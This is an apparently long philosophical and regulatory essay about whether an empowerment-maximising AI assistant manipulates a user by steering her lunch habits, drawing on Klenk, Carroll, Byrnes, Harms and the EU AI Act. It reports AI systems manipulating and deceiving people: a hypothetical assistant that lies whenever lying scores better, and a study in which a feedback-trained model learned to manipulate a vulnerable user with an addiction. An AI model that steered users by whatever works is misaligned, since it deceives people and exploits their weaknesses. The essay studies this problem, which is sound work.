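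The metaphor fits one kind of assistant particularly well. Suppose it tries several wordings on Ines, records where she eats after each one, and sends more of whichever gets her to eat somewhere else. If the wording that works best makes her feel dull beside her colleagues, the assistant will settle on it without understanding what dullness is or why it bothers her.

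## Can an assistant manipulate without meaning to?

An assistant can settle on hurtful wording by trial and error even if nobody who built it wished Ines ill. Whether it has manipulated her depends partly on how much intention manipulation requires. Noggle, for example, holds that a manipulator must be trying to move someone away from an ideal.

Designers of an empowerment-motivated assistant can also argue that it has nothing to manipulate Ines into. Manipulators usually want their target to make a particular choice, as Irving wants Tonya to change her plans, but the assistant has no preference about which lunch Ines chooses.

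### No favourite lunch

The defence is right that effective empowerment doesn't depend on which place Ines prefers. If she went to the Korean place 85% of the time and to the soup place 5%, her score would still be 0.85 bits.

But she already has a habit, so the assistant isn't neutral about today's lunch. Her score would rise to 1.02 bits if she went to the soup place 80% of the time and the Korean place 10%, and fall to 0.57 if she went to the soup place 90% of the time and gave up the Korean place. The assistant gains whenever she goes less often to her usual place, whichever place that is. Similarly, a broadcaster who wants a close election because it draws viewers has no favourite party but always gains by helping the one that is behind. Voters who found out would not be consoled to hear that the coverage would have leaned the other way if the polls had been different.

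The defence works better if empowerment is meant in the strict sense. Changing her habits then raises the score only when what she does now affects what she could do later, as enrolling in the cooking class does.

Goal-attainment power is neutral between goals by design, but that doesn't protect people from manipulation, because an assistant can be neutral about the result and still use manipulative means. In the office kitchen, the assistant had no view about what people should cook, but it lied to all of them.

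### How much intention is needed

The designers could make the narrower claim that the assistant isn't trying to deceive or pressure anyone, but some philosophers think manipulation doesn't require that. Marcia Baron (2014) argues that it can be enough to intend to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. Kate Manne (2014) argues that the motive can even be unconscious. In her example, a woman gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, and they feel guilty. She may want them to feel that way, though she thinks of herself as generous.

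Recklessness fits designers better than software, because a reckless person knows about a risk and takes it anyway. Designers who know that hurtful messages sometimes work best, and who let the system choose messages by results alone, are reckless. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, describes a similar case involving website tools that test several designs and automatically install the one that performs best. The winning design may contain a trick that makes a service hard to cancel. The person who ran the test wanted sales and never chose the trick, but Klenk thinks we may still say they acted manipulatively.

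The software itself is a harder case. Most people think AI systems lack intentions, although recent progress has reopened the debate. Klenk cites Sven Nyholm (2022) in connection with the idea that we might speak as if an AI system manipulates, much as we say that a chess program wants the queen. He also notes that Jessica Pepp and colleagues (2022) have discussed defining manipulation without reference to intention. This looser sense of manipulation may not be enough to assign blame, which has to fall on people, but it is enough to decide whether the assistant should keep sending Ines the message.

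This has happened in an experiment. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes taking a language model that had already had safety training and training it further, rewarding it only for getting a thumbs-up from users. Its ratings improved, but in rare cases it also began to manipulate particular users. One of them, Pedro, had a methamphetamine addiction, which was recorded in the model's memory.

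### Using whatever works

Klenk's *indifference account* is meant to cover cases like these. Most accounts define manipulation by what the manipulator was trying to do to the other person's mind, while Klenk focuses on why the influencer chose this means of influence. On his account, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the influencer didn't choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the person. The first condition rules out accidents, such as a very tall stranger who intimidates people by standing there. Anyone who chooses a means only because it works meets the second. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, where the speaker may say something true but doesn't care whether it is.

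In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk uses "revealing reasons" to cover anything that makes a person more likely to do what their reasons support, and to do it because they recognise those reasons. Pictures and shows of feeling can qualify, not just arguments.

That paper sets out an earlier version, in which Klenk called manipulation negligent influence. Under this version, influence is manipulative if the influencer would have chosen the same method even if it had not revealed reasons to the person. In one of Klenk's examples, a politician who doesn't care about the environment discovers that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins. Klenk counts this as manipulation, even though the voters have reasoned well, because the politician used the arguments only to get elected.

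Klenk adds a further condition, that any method the influencer had chosen would have revealed reasons. This is meant to deal with a target like Mr Spock, who responds only to proofs but whom it should still be possible to manipulate. The condition doesn't seem to help, because anything that influences Spock reveals reasons to him, so both conditions are always met.

On Klenk's account, an influence can be manipulative without anyone intending it, because we can ask about its function instead. The function of a "watch next video" button is to keep someone watching. If revealing reasons isn't also its function, the button is manipulative, whatever anyone intended.

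Ines's assistant gains the same 0.34 bits of goal-attainment power whether a lesson in scheduling orders or a lie about the deadline gets her to order in time. Suppose the lesson has a 60% chance of working and the lie 70%. Ignoring what the assistant might lose later if she caught the lie, the expected gains are 0.20 and 0.24 bits, so it lies. If the lie had only a 50% chance, its expected gain would be 0.17 bits, and the assistant would teach. In the second case Ines gets an honest and useful lesson, but on Klenk's account the assistant has still manipulated her, because honesty played no part in the choice.

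Klenk doubts that anyone can recognise manipulation from wording alone. "You promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or an ordinary reminder. He suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. In case A, an assistant with that aim would have sorted the list by something Ines cares about. In case B, it would have asked whether she wanted more variety, and dropped the streak if she didn't. In cases C and E, its output would have been different only on some days, such as when the soup was the best choice or the soup place had news of its own. In case D, the lessons might have been exactly the same.

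A difference in this comparison is evidence that the assistant was indifferent to her reasons, but finding no difference doesn't prove that it cared about them. The honest lesson about scheduling would show no difference.

### Does the account condemn too much?

Klenk himself sees a risk that every generative AI system will count as manipulative. A basic language model produces text by predicting it, and an empowerment-motivated assistant picks whatever raises its score, so neither does anything in order to reveal reasons. Telling Ines about the fifth place would then be as manipulative as making her feel stuck in a rut. All five cases would fail the test, so it would not help us decide which of them to allow.

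Klenk can reply that an influence either is manipulation or isn't, but how wrong it is depends on the setting. Lovers manipulate each other without doing wrong. Parents manipulate small children, and this becomes less acceptable as the children grow up. So the announcement in case E could be manipulative and still be all right. This reply keeps the account from being absurd, but the judge now needs something else to tell E from B, such as whether the push misled Ines or exploited a weakness.

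Another objection starts from a case Klenk uses in his own defence. A marketer puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine, without caring about the goals of the people who pass by. Klenk says this isn't manipulation, because caring about how one influences people is enough. But suppose the marketer would have put up a misleading poster if it had seemed likely to sell more. Passers-by would see the same poster and learn the same facts, but on Klenk's test the marketer would now be manipulating them. Anyone who thinks manipulation is something done to the target will find that hard to believe.

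The passers-by can complain that they were merely lucky. That is a weak complaint about one poster, but a much more serious one about an assistant that messages Ines every day for years. She can't check every message, and the honest ones don't assure her that the next will be honest, because the assistant will drop honesty when something else works better. The account is therefore more useful for judging the assistant than for judging any single message. Klenk allows for this when he suggests that a recommender system can itself function manipulatively.

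Klenk acknowledges that the idea of "revealing reasons" also needs more work. The same words can reveal a reason to a newcomer but only prod someone who already knows the area.

### What an engineer could measure

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2023) look for measurable features of a system. They find that notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They keep intent but redefine it so that it can apply to software.

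A system has an incentive to change people if doing so improves its score. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) notes that recommender systems, for example, may score better by making their users more predictable. Under effective empowerment, Ines's assistant also has an incentive to change her, because it scores better by making her less predictable.

A system has intent, in this sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require anything like a human mind, but it does require a systematic pattern rather than chance. An assistant that shuffled the list at random every morning would sometimes put the soup last, and Ines might eat elsewhere because of it. But if the assistant puts the soup last after she has been there three days running, and stops once she has varied her lunches, the simplest explanation is that it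 orders the list to improve the score.

Covertness is how unaware Ines is of the ways the system is trying to change her. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts it as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. Harm is the hardest criterion to apply because someone has to decide which changes leave Ines worse off, and eating at a wider range of restaurants might be an improvement.

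Carroll and colleagues propose that a system is manipulative if it acts as though it had an incentive to change someone and was pursuing that incentive intentionally and covertly. Their definition does not require harm. Case A fits it well under effective empowerment, and Case C fits if the assistant hides that its aim is variety. The definition avoids the question of whether the machine really has intentions, but, like the hidden-influence account, it largely misses the open pressure in Case B.

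Smith and colleagues use a similar definition for AI systems, covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. They measure shifts in people's beliefs, which suits a chatbot that gives advice but could miss the effect of the reordered list altogether, because Ines might change where she eats without changing her mind about any of the food.

### Caring whether she understands

The neutrality defence would be stronger if the designers built an assistant with no stake in what Ines ends up wanting, including whether she wants variety. It would give her relevant information and leave the rest to her. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes finds that this idea fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation rather well, but he rejects it.

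Byrnes thinks that nobody can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener ends up understanding it. He wants an AI system to behave like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for a clearer explanation. A system that didn't care whether people understood would be unhelpful or incomprehensible. But a system that does this is optimising for what the listener believes, and because beliefs and desires are closely linked, it will also affect what people want.

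He is thinking of advanced AI explaining difficult truths about its own safety. Telling Ines that a fifth lunch place has opened is very different, because it takes no teaching skill. The objection does apply to case D, since a cooking teacher who didn't care whether she learned would only read out a recipe.

Someone could reply that a teacher can care whether Ines learns to cook without caring whether she then does it. A good teacher might try three ways of explaining how to keep a sauce from splitting, and be satisfied if she mastered it and went back to buying soup. Byrnes would point out that the teacher can foresee that she will probably want the soup less. But the teacher can foresee this change without choosing the lesson in order to cause it. The reply doesn't include a way to train a system to do the same, particularly one that can predict very well how each explanation will affect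 her.

Klenk's account supports the same conclusion. Someone who aims to reveal reasons to Ines has to care whether she sees them, so an assistant indifferent to everything in her mind would fail his test too. The problem is that effective empowerment gives the assistant a stake in how Ines chooses but not in whether she understands.

### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

The prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator. Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation. In the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a non-binding document first published that same month, the Commission breaks it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

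1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

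The EU AI Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate, according to the European Commission. Citing Carroll and colleagues, the Commission explains that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn to game the human feedback it is trained on, whatever its provider intended. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written while the Act was still a draft, proposed interpreting "purposefully" through incentives, intent and covertness. It defined intent as planning towards an objective, which doesn't require human intention either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban applies without any intention to manipulate. Merely incidental behaviour falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

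The designers of Ines's assistant therefore couldn't rely on their good intentions. It also wouldn't help them that the assistant has no favourite lunch, because a system can pursue an objective implicitly, and an effect is enough even without an objective.

The harm condition excludes the lunch case. The Commission interprets significant harm as a serious effect on someone's physical or psychological health, or on their finances. It considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The verdicts in the table come from applying these conditions to the five cases.

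| | Does it use a technique the rule covers? | Does it materially distort behaviour? | Could it cause significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Reordered list | Arguably, as misdirection | Unlikely while scrolling is easy | Not with lunch, but possibly with jobs |
| B. Streak and "rut" messages | Arguably, if they exploit a weakness | Possibly, if they are persistent | Possibly, for someone with an eating disorder |
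| C. Suggestion with a reason and an off switch | Only if the reason misleads | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| D. Cooking lessons she agreed to | No | No | No |
| E. News of a fifth place | Only if selective news misleads | Unlikely | Very unlikely |

As described, none of the five meets the rule, though B comes closest if the circumstances change. The Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot meant to support a healthy lifestyle. If it exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water, and this could cause a heart attack, the ban applies even if the provider did not intend the harm. A streak for new foods could do comparable damage to someone recovering from an eating disorder.

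The Commission normally asks how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, but it allows authorities to consider a specific individual when the influence is highly tailored, as Ines's list is. Developers may experiment with manipulative techniques in the laboratory before release, but that exemption doesn't cover real-world tests, such as trying out wordings on Ines.

The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans in Article 5 narrowly because fines for breaking them can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An assistant can therefore manipulate people without breaching Article 5.

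Other European laws still apply, including the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make consumers take decisions about purchases they otherwise wouldn't have. Authorities don't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. In case C, everything the message says is true and Ines ends up buying a lunch, so the directive may fit better than Article 5 if a business runs the assistant.

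## How the nudge differs from teaching and informing

Almost nobody would object to the cooking lessons in case D, yet they may change Ines more than anything else the assistant does. If they go well, she may come to care about things that bore her now, such as sharp knives and fresh herbs.

So a push isn't manipulation just because it changes what she wants or because somebody designed it to give her more options, since good teachers do both on purpose. The "rut" messages must differ from the lessons in how the change comes about, or in the aims of whoever causes it.

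### Counsel and manipulation

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes suggests why the line is so hard to draw. He thinks people ordinarily trace an action back to whoever's free will set it going. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people treat the press as Bob's doing. But everything a person wants has causes outside their will, including hunger hormones and circumstances. The better someone can predict how Ines will react to each message, the less sense it makes to say that her choice began with her. Byrnes expects very capable AI systems to predict people so well that the everyday distinction will hardly restrain them.

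He adds that people call influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. That is why bookshops sell *How to Win Friends and Influence People* and not a book about manipulating them. Designers who call their streak "coaching" may also be choosing the word that fits their opinion of it.

Byrnes reviews the definitions that alignment researchers have proposed, adds some of his own, and guesses that none is precise enough to build into an AI system. But he wants a definition that would hold up against a system much cleverer than people. A looser one is enough for judging a lunch app, as some of the comments on his post suggest. One commenter points out that some cases are clear, because people can consent to having someone work on their desires, as they do with therapists and life coaches. Another answers that some people who consent to therapy or coaching later feel manipulated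 by the therapist or coach. People who consent are predicting that the coach will help, which doesn't mean they approve in advance of whatever the coach goes on to do.

Byrnes criticizes Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), which argues that safe AI can simply empower people, without a detailed model of human values, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more power. In his reply to Byrnes, Cannell concedes that an AI system with this aim might best increase people's long-term potential by manipulating them. He thinks every approach to alignment faces this trade-off, and that parents face a mundane version of it. So even a strong advocate of empowerment doesn't claim that aiming to empower people distinguishes counsel from manipulation.

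### Keeping her as she would have been

The alignment researcher Max Harms admitted in 2024 that he couldn't formally define the difference between counsel and manipulation, and suggested penalising both alike until someone could. His formula scores an assistant by multiplying the power it gives a person by a number between 0 and 1. That number measures how closely the person's values resemble what they would have been if the assistant had done nothing.

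Suppose cooking lessons would raise Ines's power by 10 points but leave her values only 60% similar to that baseline, because she would come to love cooking. The lessons score 6 (10 × 0.6). A recipe card that she follows without interest might raise her power by 7 points without changing her values, so it scores 7, and the assistant gives her the card. Harms himself says the penalty for changing her values would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy.

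Byrnes objected that plain facts also change what people want. Harms replied that the penalty should apply to a person's ultimate values and not to their plans. He gave the example of a drive home when he had meant to pass through a small town but took a detour because an accident had closed the road. He no longer wanted to get to the town, but he still wanted to get home. In his view, an assistant could therefore tell someone that a shop has closed, but it shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs' suffering. Byrnes then added a note that his objection might be overstated.

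Harms's reply explains why the announcement in case E isn't manipulation, but it doesn't do the same for the lessons in case D, because good teaching often changes what people care about for its own sake. Even the pig example is doubtful, since many people would say that someone who cares more after hearing an accurate account of how farmed pigs live has learned something. Harms agrees that his stopgap is bad.

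The baseline isn't neutral either. If a delivery company's adverts would have made Ines crave burgers by spring, an assistant that blocked them would move her away from the baseline and score lower for protecting her.

Measuring the change is also hard, because people's answers shift on their own. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They gave everyone the same six choices in every session, and analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to the same choice about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some came to rely on fewer features of the patients, which may mean their way of deciding had changed. Others just seemed inconsistent. A designer who compared Ines's answers before and after a lesson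 would therefore find some differences even if the lesson had no effect.

### Which version of her should the assistant serve?

Comparing Ines with the baseline is one way to decide which version of a changing person an assistant should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight such ways in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They represent a person's preferences at any moment as a rule that scores the assistant's actions, and those actions can change which rule the person has.

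In one of their examples, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He would now score the first showing at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further showing at +100. If the assistant adds up his scores as he gives them at the time, the total is 0 after two showings and +100 after three, so an assistant that looks at least three steps ahead turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

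The table gives the eight objectives and the main trouble that Carroll and colleagues find with each.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each moment | The assistant gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they end up | Anything that wins them over by the end counts as success |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Early preferences get locked in, even if the person would have outgrown them |
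| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the assistant | The assistant has no reason to help them develop further, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the assistant may not alter how they change | Doing nothing is often the only thing allowed |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | The assistant is less capable and may still offer clickbait |
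| Privileged reward | One version that the designers treat as correct | Someone has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Doing nothing may be the only thing that none of them would mind |

Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning roughly follow the real-time objective, and that the usual way of training language models on human ratings is close to the final objective. They adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how serving the initial person can fail, though it sounds safer. In it, a character named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition urges him into a life he will dislike.

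ParetoUD, one of the paper's own proposals, permits an influence only if every version of the person is at least as satisfied with the assistant as without it. It would probably prevent the assistant from teaching Ines to cook. Suppose she now rates soup above a home-cooked lunch but would rate the home-cooked lunch higher after the lessons. If the lessons change what she eats, her present self would rate the result as worse, so ParetoUD would not permit them.

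They conclude that designers have to either build an assistant so cautious that it may do very little or judge which influences are acceptable. They don't despair about this, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of it. They also point out that influence may be the main thing users want from educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

The same scores can describe very different cases. If Bob's assistant offered piano practice instead of conspiracy theories, and he hated it until he could play and loved it afterwards, the scores could be identical, but most people would approve. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that people in their model can score what happens to them but can't directly score a change in their own preferences. Ines may want to become someone who enjoys cooking, but the calculation doesn't directly include that wish.

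### How the change came about

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment and philosophy, looks for the difference in how a person's values change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that people's values can change, that only some of these changes are legitimate, and that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones.

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel dozes through a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Daniel and Elsa end up with the same taste, so the taste can't explain why only Elsa's case is disturbing. Ammann's explanation is that Daniel directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Finley acquires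 the taste from a recommender system that keeps serving up jazz videos, and Ammann finds that case ambiguous.

In case A, Ines is a little worse off than Finley because she never set out to eat more widely and can't stop a process she doesn't know about. She does better in case C, provided the off switch works and the message gives the assistant's real aim. On Ammann's view, an assistant could also wrong her without pushing her at all. If it filled in her usual order every day, as an Empower assistant for lunch would, it might keep her from finding out that she likes something else.

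A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests a related test, asking whether a person trusts in advance the opinions they will have afterwards. People refuse heroin even though they expect to enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust the judgment they would have after taking it. Before Ines receives any messages, someone could ask her whether, if she had a new taste for variety after a month of them, she would see it as a discovery about herself. She has to answer beforehand, because a successful cult also leaves its members glad they joined. The test is imperfect, because people find it hard to predict how an unfamiliar experience will change them.

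### Five differences between teaching and manipulation

Understanding is the most natural way to distinguish teaching from a nudge, but it doesn't fully separate them. Ines learns why a sauce splits, whereas a streak gives her nothing to understand. But children learn table manners before they can follow any reason for them, cooks learn to chop by repetition, and an inspiring teacher often passes on enthusiasm long before the students grasp the subject. Manipulation can also work through understanding, as when James used excellent arguments against his cousin Jacques, who understood them perfectly.

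Being able to assess and reject what you are told doesn't distinguish teaching from manipulation. A beginner often can't assess what a teacher says. If the cooking teacher says that the dough needs an hour to rise, Ines has to take it on trust, and that doesn't make the teacher a manipulator. And she may find it easy to dismiss an advert that is plainly trying to manipulate her.

Cooperation seems a more promising way to distinguish teaching from manipulation, since Ines agreed to the lessons, but it isn't a reliable test. Millions of children sit through compulsory algebra against their will, which one might call coercion but hardly anyone would call manipulation. People also cooperate eagerly with confidence tricksters, so willingness isn't enough to show that an influence isn't manipulative.

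The philosopher R. M. Hare proposed in the 1960s that the difference between teaching and indoctrination lies in how the teacher feels about disagreement. An educator hopes that pupils will start to think for themselves, while an indoctrinator watches for signs of independent thought and tries to suppress it. This test works well for politics, ethics and everyday choices such as what to have for lunch. It works less well for arithmetic, because no teacher will accept 54 as the answer to seven times eight. It also excuses anyone who doesn't care about the result. Someone who lies to a friend just to see what she will do is content with whatever she does, but has still deceived her.

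Another commenter on Byrnes's post has a version that handles arithmetic better. Suppose an AI system wants everybody to want pink ponies, and adapts its arguments to each listener until they do. An observer can predict the result without knowing who is listening. To predict the result of honest counsel, the observer needs to know about the listener, because the advice depends on what that person values. The commenter grants that good advice may sometimes lead everyone to the same conclusion. Pupils all arrive at 56 because it is true, and an honest teacher would stop teaching it if it weren't.

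This is the most useful of the five for judging Ines's assistant. If the assistant maximises effective empowerment, anyone who knows only that a person has a habit can predict that it will push them towards variety. A friend would first ask Ines why she keeps going to the same place.

The last suggestion, that manipulation leaves changes that are hard to undo, fits teaching better than the nudge. The effect of the reordered list may vanish on the day the app sorts by distance again, but Ines can't unlearn how to read, and someone with a trained ear may never again enjoy the school orchestra.

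### Children and required courses

Harvey Siegel's work on indoctrination explains why teaching children without giving reasons can be acceptable. Philosophers of education have variously defined indoctrination by the teacher's aim, the method or the kind of belief taught. In *Educating Reason* (1988), Siegel looks instead at how pupils hold their beliefs afterwards. Indoctrinated pupils hold them without regard to evidence and can't properly question them.

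A parent who teaches a four-year-old to share before she can follow the argument for it isn't indoctrinating her if she can still ask for the reasons later and the parent helps her do so. A good compulsory statistics course isn't indoctrination either, because it equips even unwilling students to catch the lecturer's mistakes.

Critics reply that this builds in a preference for critical thinking that not every family or culture shares. Siegel answers that anyone who asks why they should care about reasons is already asking for a reason, but this may not satisfy a parent who wants a child to keep the family's faith. It is less controversial for adults like Ines, who can already ask for reasons and mostly expect them.

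Siegel's idea suggests asking whether a push leaves Ines better or worse able to judge similar pushes. The cooking lessons improve her judgment, because she can taste whether the teacher's recipes are any good. The "rut" messages worsen it if she comes to see wanting soup as a symptom of a rut. The news about the fifth place does neither, but people who pass on facts only have to be accurate and select them fairly. They don't have to improve her judgment.

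### Learning to want what you can't yet appreciate

Designers can still argue that Ines is a poor judge of variety because she has never lived with it. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) offers the best support for this argument. It discusses people who try to acquire a value they don't yet fully have, such as a student who takes a music appreciation class without enjoying the symphonies. Her real reason to listen is the value of the music, but she can't see that value clearly yet, so she may motivate herself with something easier to grasp, such as a good grade or a treat she has promised herself. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic". The student acts on them knowing that they stand in for a better reason she hopes to understand later.

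Gold stars, and perhaps streaks, can therefore be an honest part of learning. If Ines wanted to become more adventurous, a streak could help her as the treat helps the student, by keeping her going through the first disappointing lunches.

The argument doesn't cover what the assistant actually does. Callard's aspirants work to change themselves, and they begin with at least a dim sense of what they are after. Ines has shown no such sense. An assistant that decides for her that she should become adventurous has taken over the part of the process that makes Callard's student admirable. It also has no better value in mind that the streak could stand in for, since it gains from her varied lunches whether or not she ever learns to appreciate them.

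Inspiring teachers are harder to classify, because they often supply the first inkling themselves. A student who never cared for poetry hears a teacher read one poem aloud and wants more. This seems acceptable because the student can judge the poem for themselves and the teacher's excitement is about the poem. A teacher who tricks a student into taking a class has still tricked them, even if the class turns out to be useful. Ines's assistant could do something like reading the poem aloud by offering her a free taste of the Korean restaurant's noodles.

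### Nudges and boosts

*Nudging and Boosting* (2017), by the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff, draws a similar distinction between nudges and *boosts*, which improve people's competence to choose. A boost needs the person's cooperation, because nobody can learn a skill without taking part, and its designers have to be open about its purpose.

Their favourite sort of boost teaches people to handle risks. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. Most people badly overestimate the chance that someone who tests positive is ill. The sum is much easier in whole numbers. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 9 of them test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 who are healthy. So roughly 9 in 98 people who test positive are ill, or about 9%. The psychologists Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer (2001) taught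 people to convert percentages into whole numbers like this in under two hours. When tested again weeks later, these people still had the skill, and had kept it better than people who had learned the formula.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest telling a nudge from a boost by removing the intervention. If people go back to their old behaviour, the intervention was probably a nudge, and if the new behaviour persists, it was probably a boost. For example, children will probably go back to the crisps when the cafeteria director puts the fruit back in the middle of the line, but someone who has learned to turn percentages into whole numbers can still do it after the teacher has left.

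The evidence doesn't fit the rule neatly. Hunt Allcott and Todd Rogers (2014) studied letters, usually called a nudge, that told American households how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. At first, people cut back when a letter arrived and then slipped. But when the letters stopped after two years, the savings shrank by only 10% to 20% a year, perhaps because the households had bought better appliances or formed new habits.

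Boosts can fade too. Daniel Fernandes, John Lynch and Richard Netemeyer (2014) pooled 201 studies of financial literacy and education and found that the teaching explained only 0.1% of the variation in financial behaviour, and that even long courses had negligible effects after 20 months. A later meta-analysis of randomised trials by Tim Kaiser and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging about behaviour, but had too little evidence to show whether the effects last.

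How long an effect lasts is therefore a clue to what an intervention did, but a poor test of whether it was manipulative. If the "rut" messages left Ines vaguely ashamed of soup for a year after they stopped, their effect would last as a boost's does, though she would have gained no skill. Many nudges that wear off at once are also harmless. For judging manipulation, it matters more that a boost works by adding to her competence and that she takes part knowing what it is for.

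### Lessons that go bad and pushes that teach

The table places each of the five cases where it most nearly belongs, and gives one change that would move it.

| Case | Closest to | What would move it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Reordered list | A nudge that teaches nothing | Ines chooses what the app sorts by, so the order tells her something |
| B. Streak and "rut" messages | Conditioning and pressure | She asks for the streak to help with a goal of her own |
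| C. Suggestion with a reason and an off switch | Informing, if the reason is the real one | The assistant picks whichever reason works |
| D. Cooking lessons she agreed to | Teaching, and a boost | The assistant picks lessons to spoil her liking for soup |
| E. News of a fifth place | Informing | The assistant reports only news that draws her away from her usual place |

Case D can go wrong even if the assistant says nothing false. Suppose the third lesson teaches Ines that many cheap restaurants make their stock from powder, and how to taste the difference. On her next visit to her usual restaurant, she tastes the powder and no longer enjoys the soup. A good cooking teacher might give the same lesson because stock matters, but an assistant might give it because Ines's effective empowerment rises when she stops liking the restaurant. The lesson passes as a boost because she understood everything,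 cooperated, and gained a lasting skill.

The choice of lessons could reveal that the assistant is trying to change what Ines eats for lunch. An honest teacher would probably also mention that the noodles next door come frozen, and would teach stock at the same point in the course to someone who never eats soup. If the assistant keeps choosing lessons that put Ines off whichever lunch she currently prefers, it is using them for the same purpose as the "rut" messages. The skill is still worth having, but she didn't agree to be steered away from soup when she agreed to learn to cook.

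The assistant's response to success also suggests a difference from teaching. Suppose Ines takes to cooking and makes her own lunch on 90% of days, splitting the rest evenly among the four places. Her effective empowerment falls from 0.85 bits to 0.67 because she has a new habit. A cooking teacher would be delighted, but an assistant that maximises effective empowerment would have a reason to stop the lessons just as she was getting good.

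A push can also become more like teaching. Instead of suggesting a place, the assistant in case C could tell Ines that she has had lunch at the soup place on 17 of the last 20 working days, and let her look at the pattern whenever she likes. This might surprise her, and it would probably make her eat elsewhere more often, so it would still raise her score. But it gives her a true fact that she can check against her memory, and it leaves her to decide whether 17 is too many. If she decides that it isn't, and the assistant then drops the subject, it has treated her much as a considerate friend would. If it brings up the number every morning until she gives in, it is nagging her, even though the number is true.

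## Does a gain in options excuse manipulation?

Even when a push is plainly manipulation, it may not be wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teacher manipulates a student into a class that opens new careers to her and makes her better at examining her own choices, so the manipulation may increase her autonomy overall. Suppose the class is statistics and the student would rather take something easier. The teacher tells her that someone else is about to take the last place, though nobody else wants it. She signs up in a hurry, does well, and two years later gets a job she couldn't otherwise have applied for.

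The teacher lied, hid the reason for the urgency and played on the student's fear of missing out. This is manipulation on any of the usual accounts, so a defence of the teacher has to rest on what the student gained.

The designers of Ines's assistant may want to use that defence, but it doesn't cover most of the assistant's pushes. The class lets the student do things she couldn't do before. The streak, if it works, gets Ines to eat in more places, but she could already have gone to all four. The defence better fits a variant of case D in which the assistant makes Ines feel guilty until she enrols in the cooking lessons. She gains a skill, so the designers can say that she is freer than before.

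### Outweighed, or not wrong at all

Hardly any philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. In one of the encyclopedia's stories, an interrogator named Irving manipulates Tonya, a captured terrorist, into saying where in a city she has hidden a bomb. Most people think he should. They could think so for either of two reasons, which lead to different views of the teacher.

They may think that manipulation is always a *pro tanto wrong*, meaning wrong so far as it goes, and that the lives saved outweigh the wrong. Irving should then use an honest method if one would work as well. Or they may think that there is only a presumption against manipulation, which some situations remove altogether. In that case Irving has no moral reason to prefer an honest method even when he has one. That sounds wrong for an interrogator but right for a footballer who feints left and runs right,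 since nobody thinks he should look for a more honest way past the defender. Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that manipulation is sometimes not wrong at all and is otherwise a pro tanto wrong that other considerations may outweigh.

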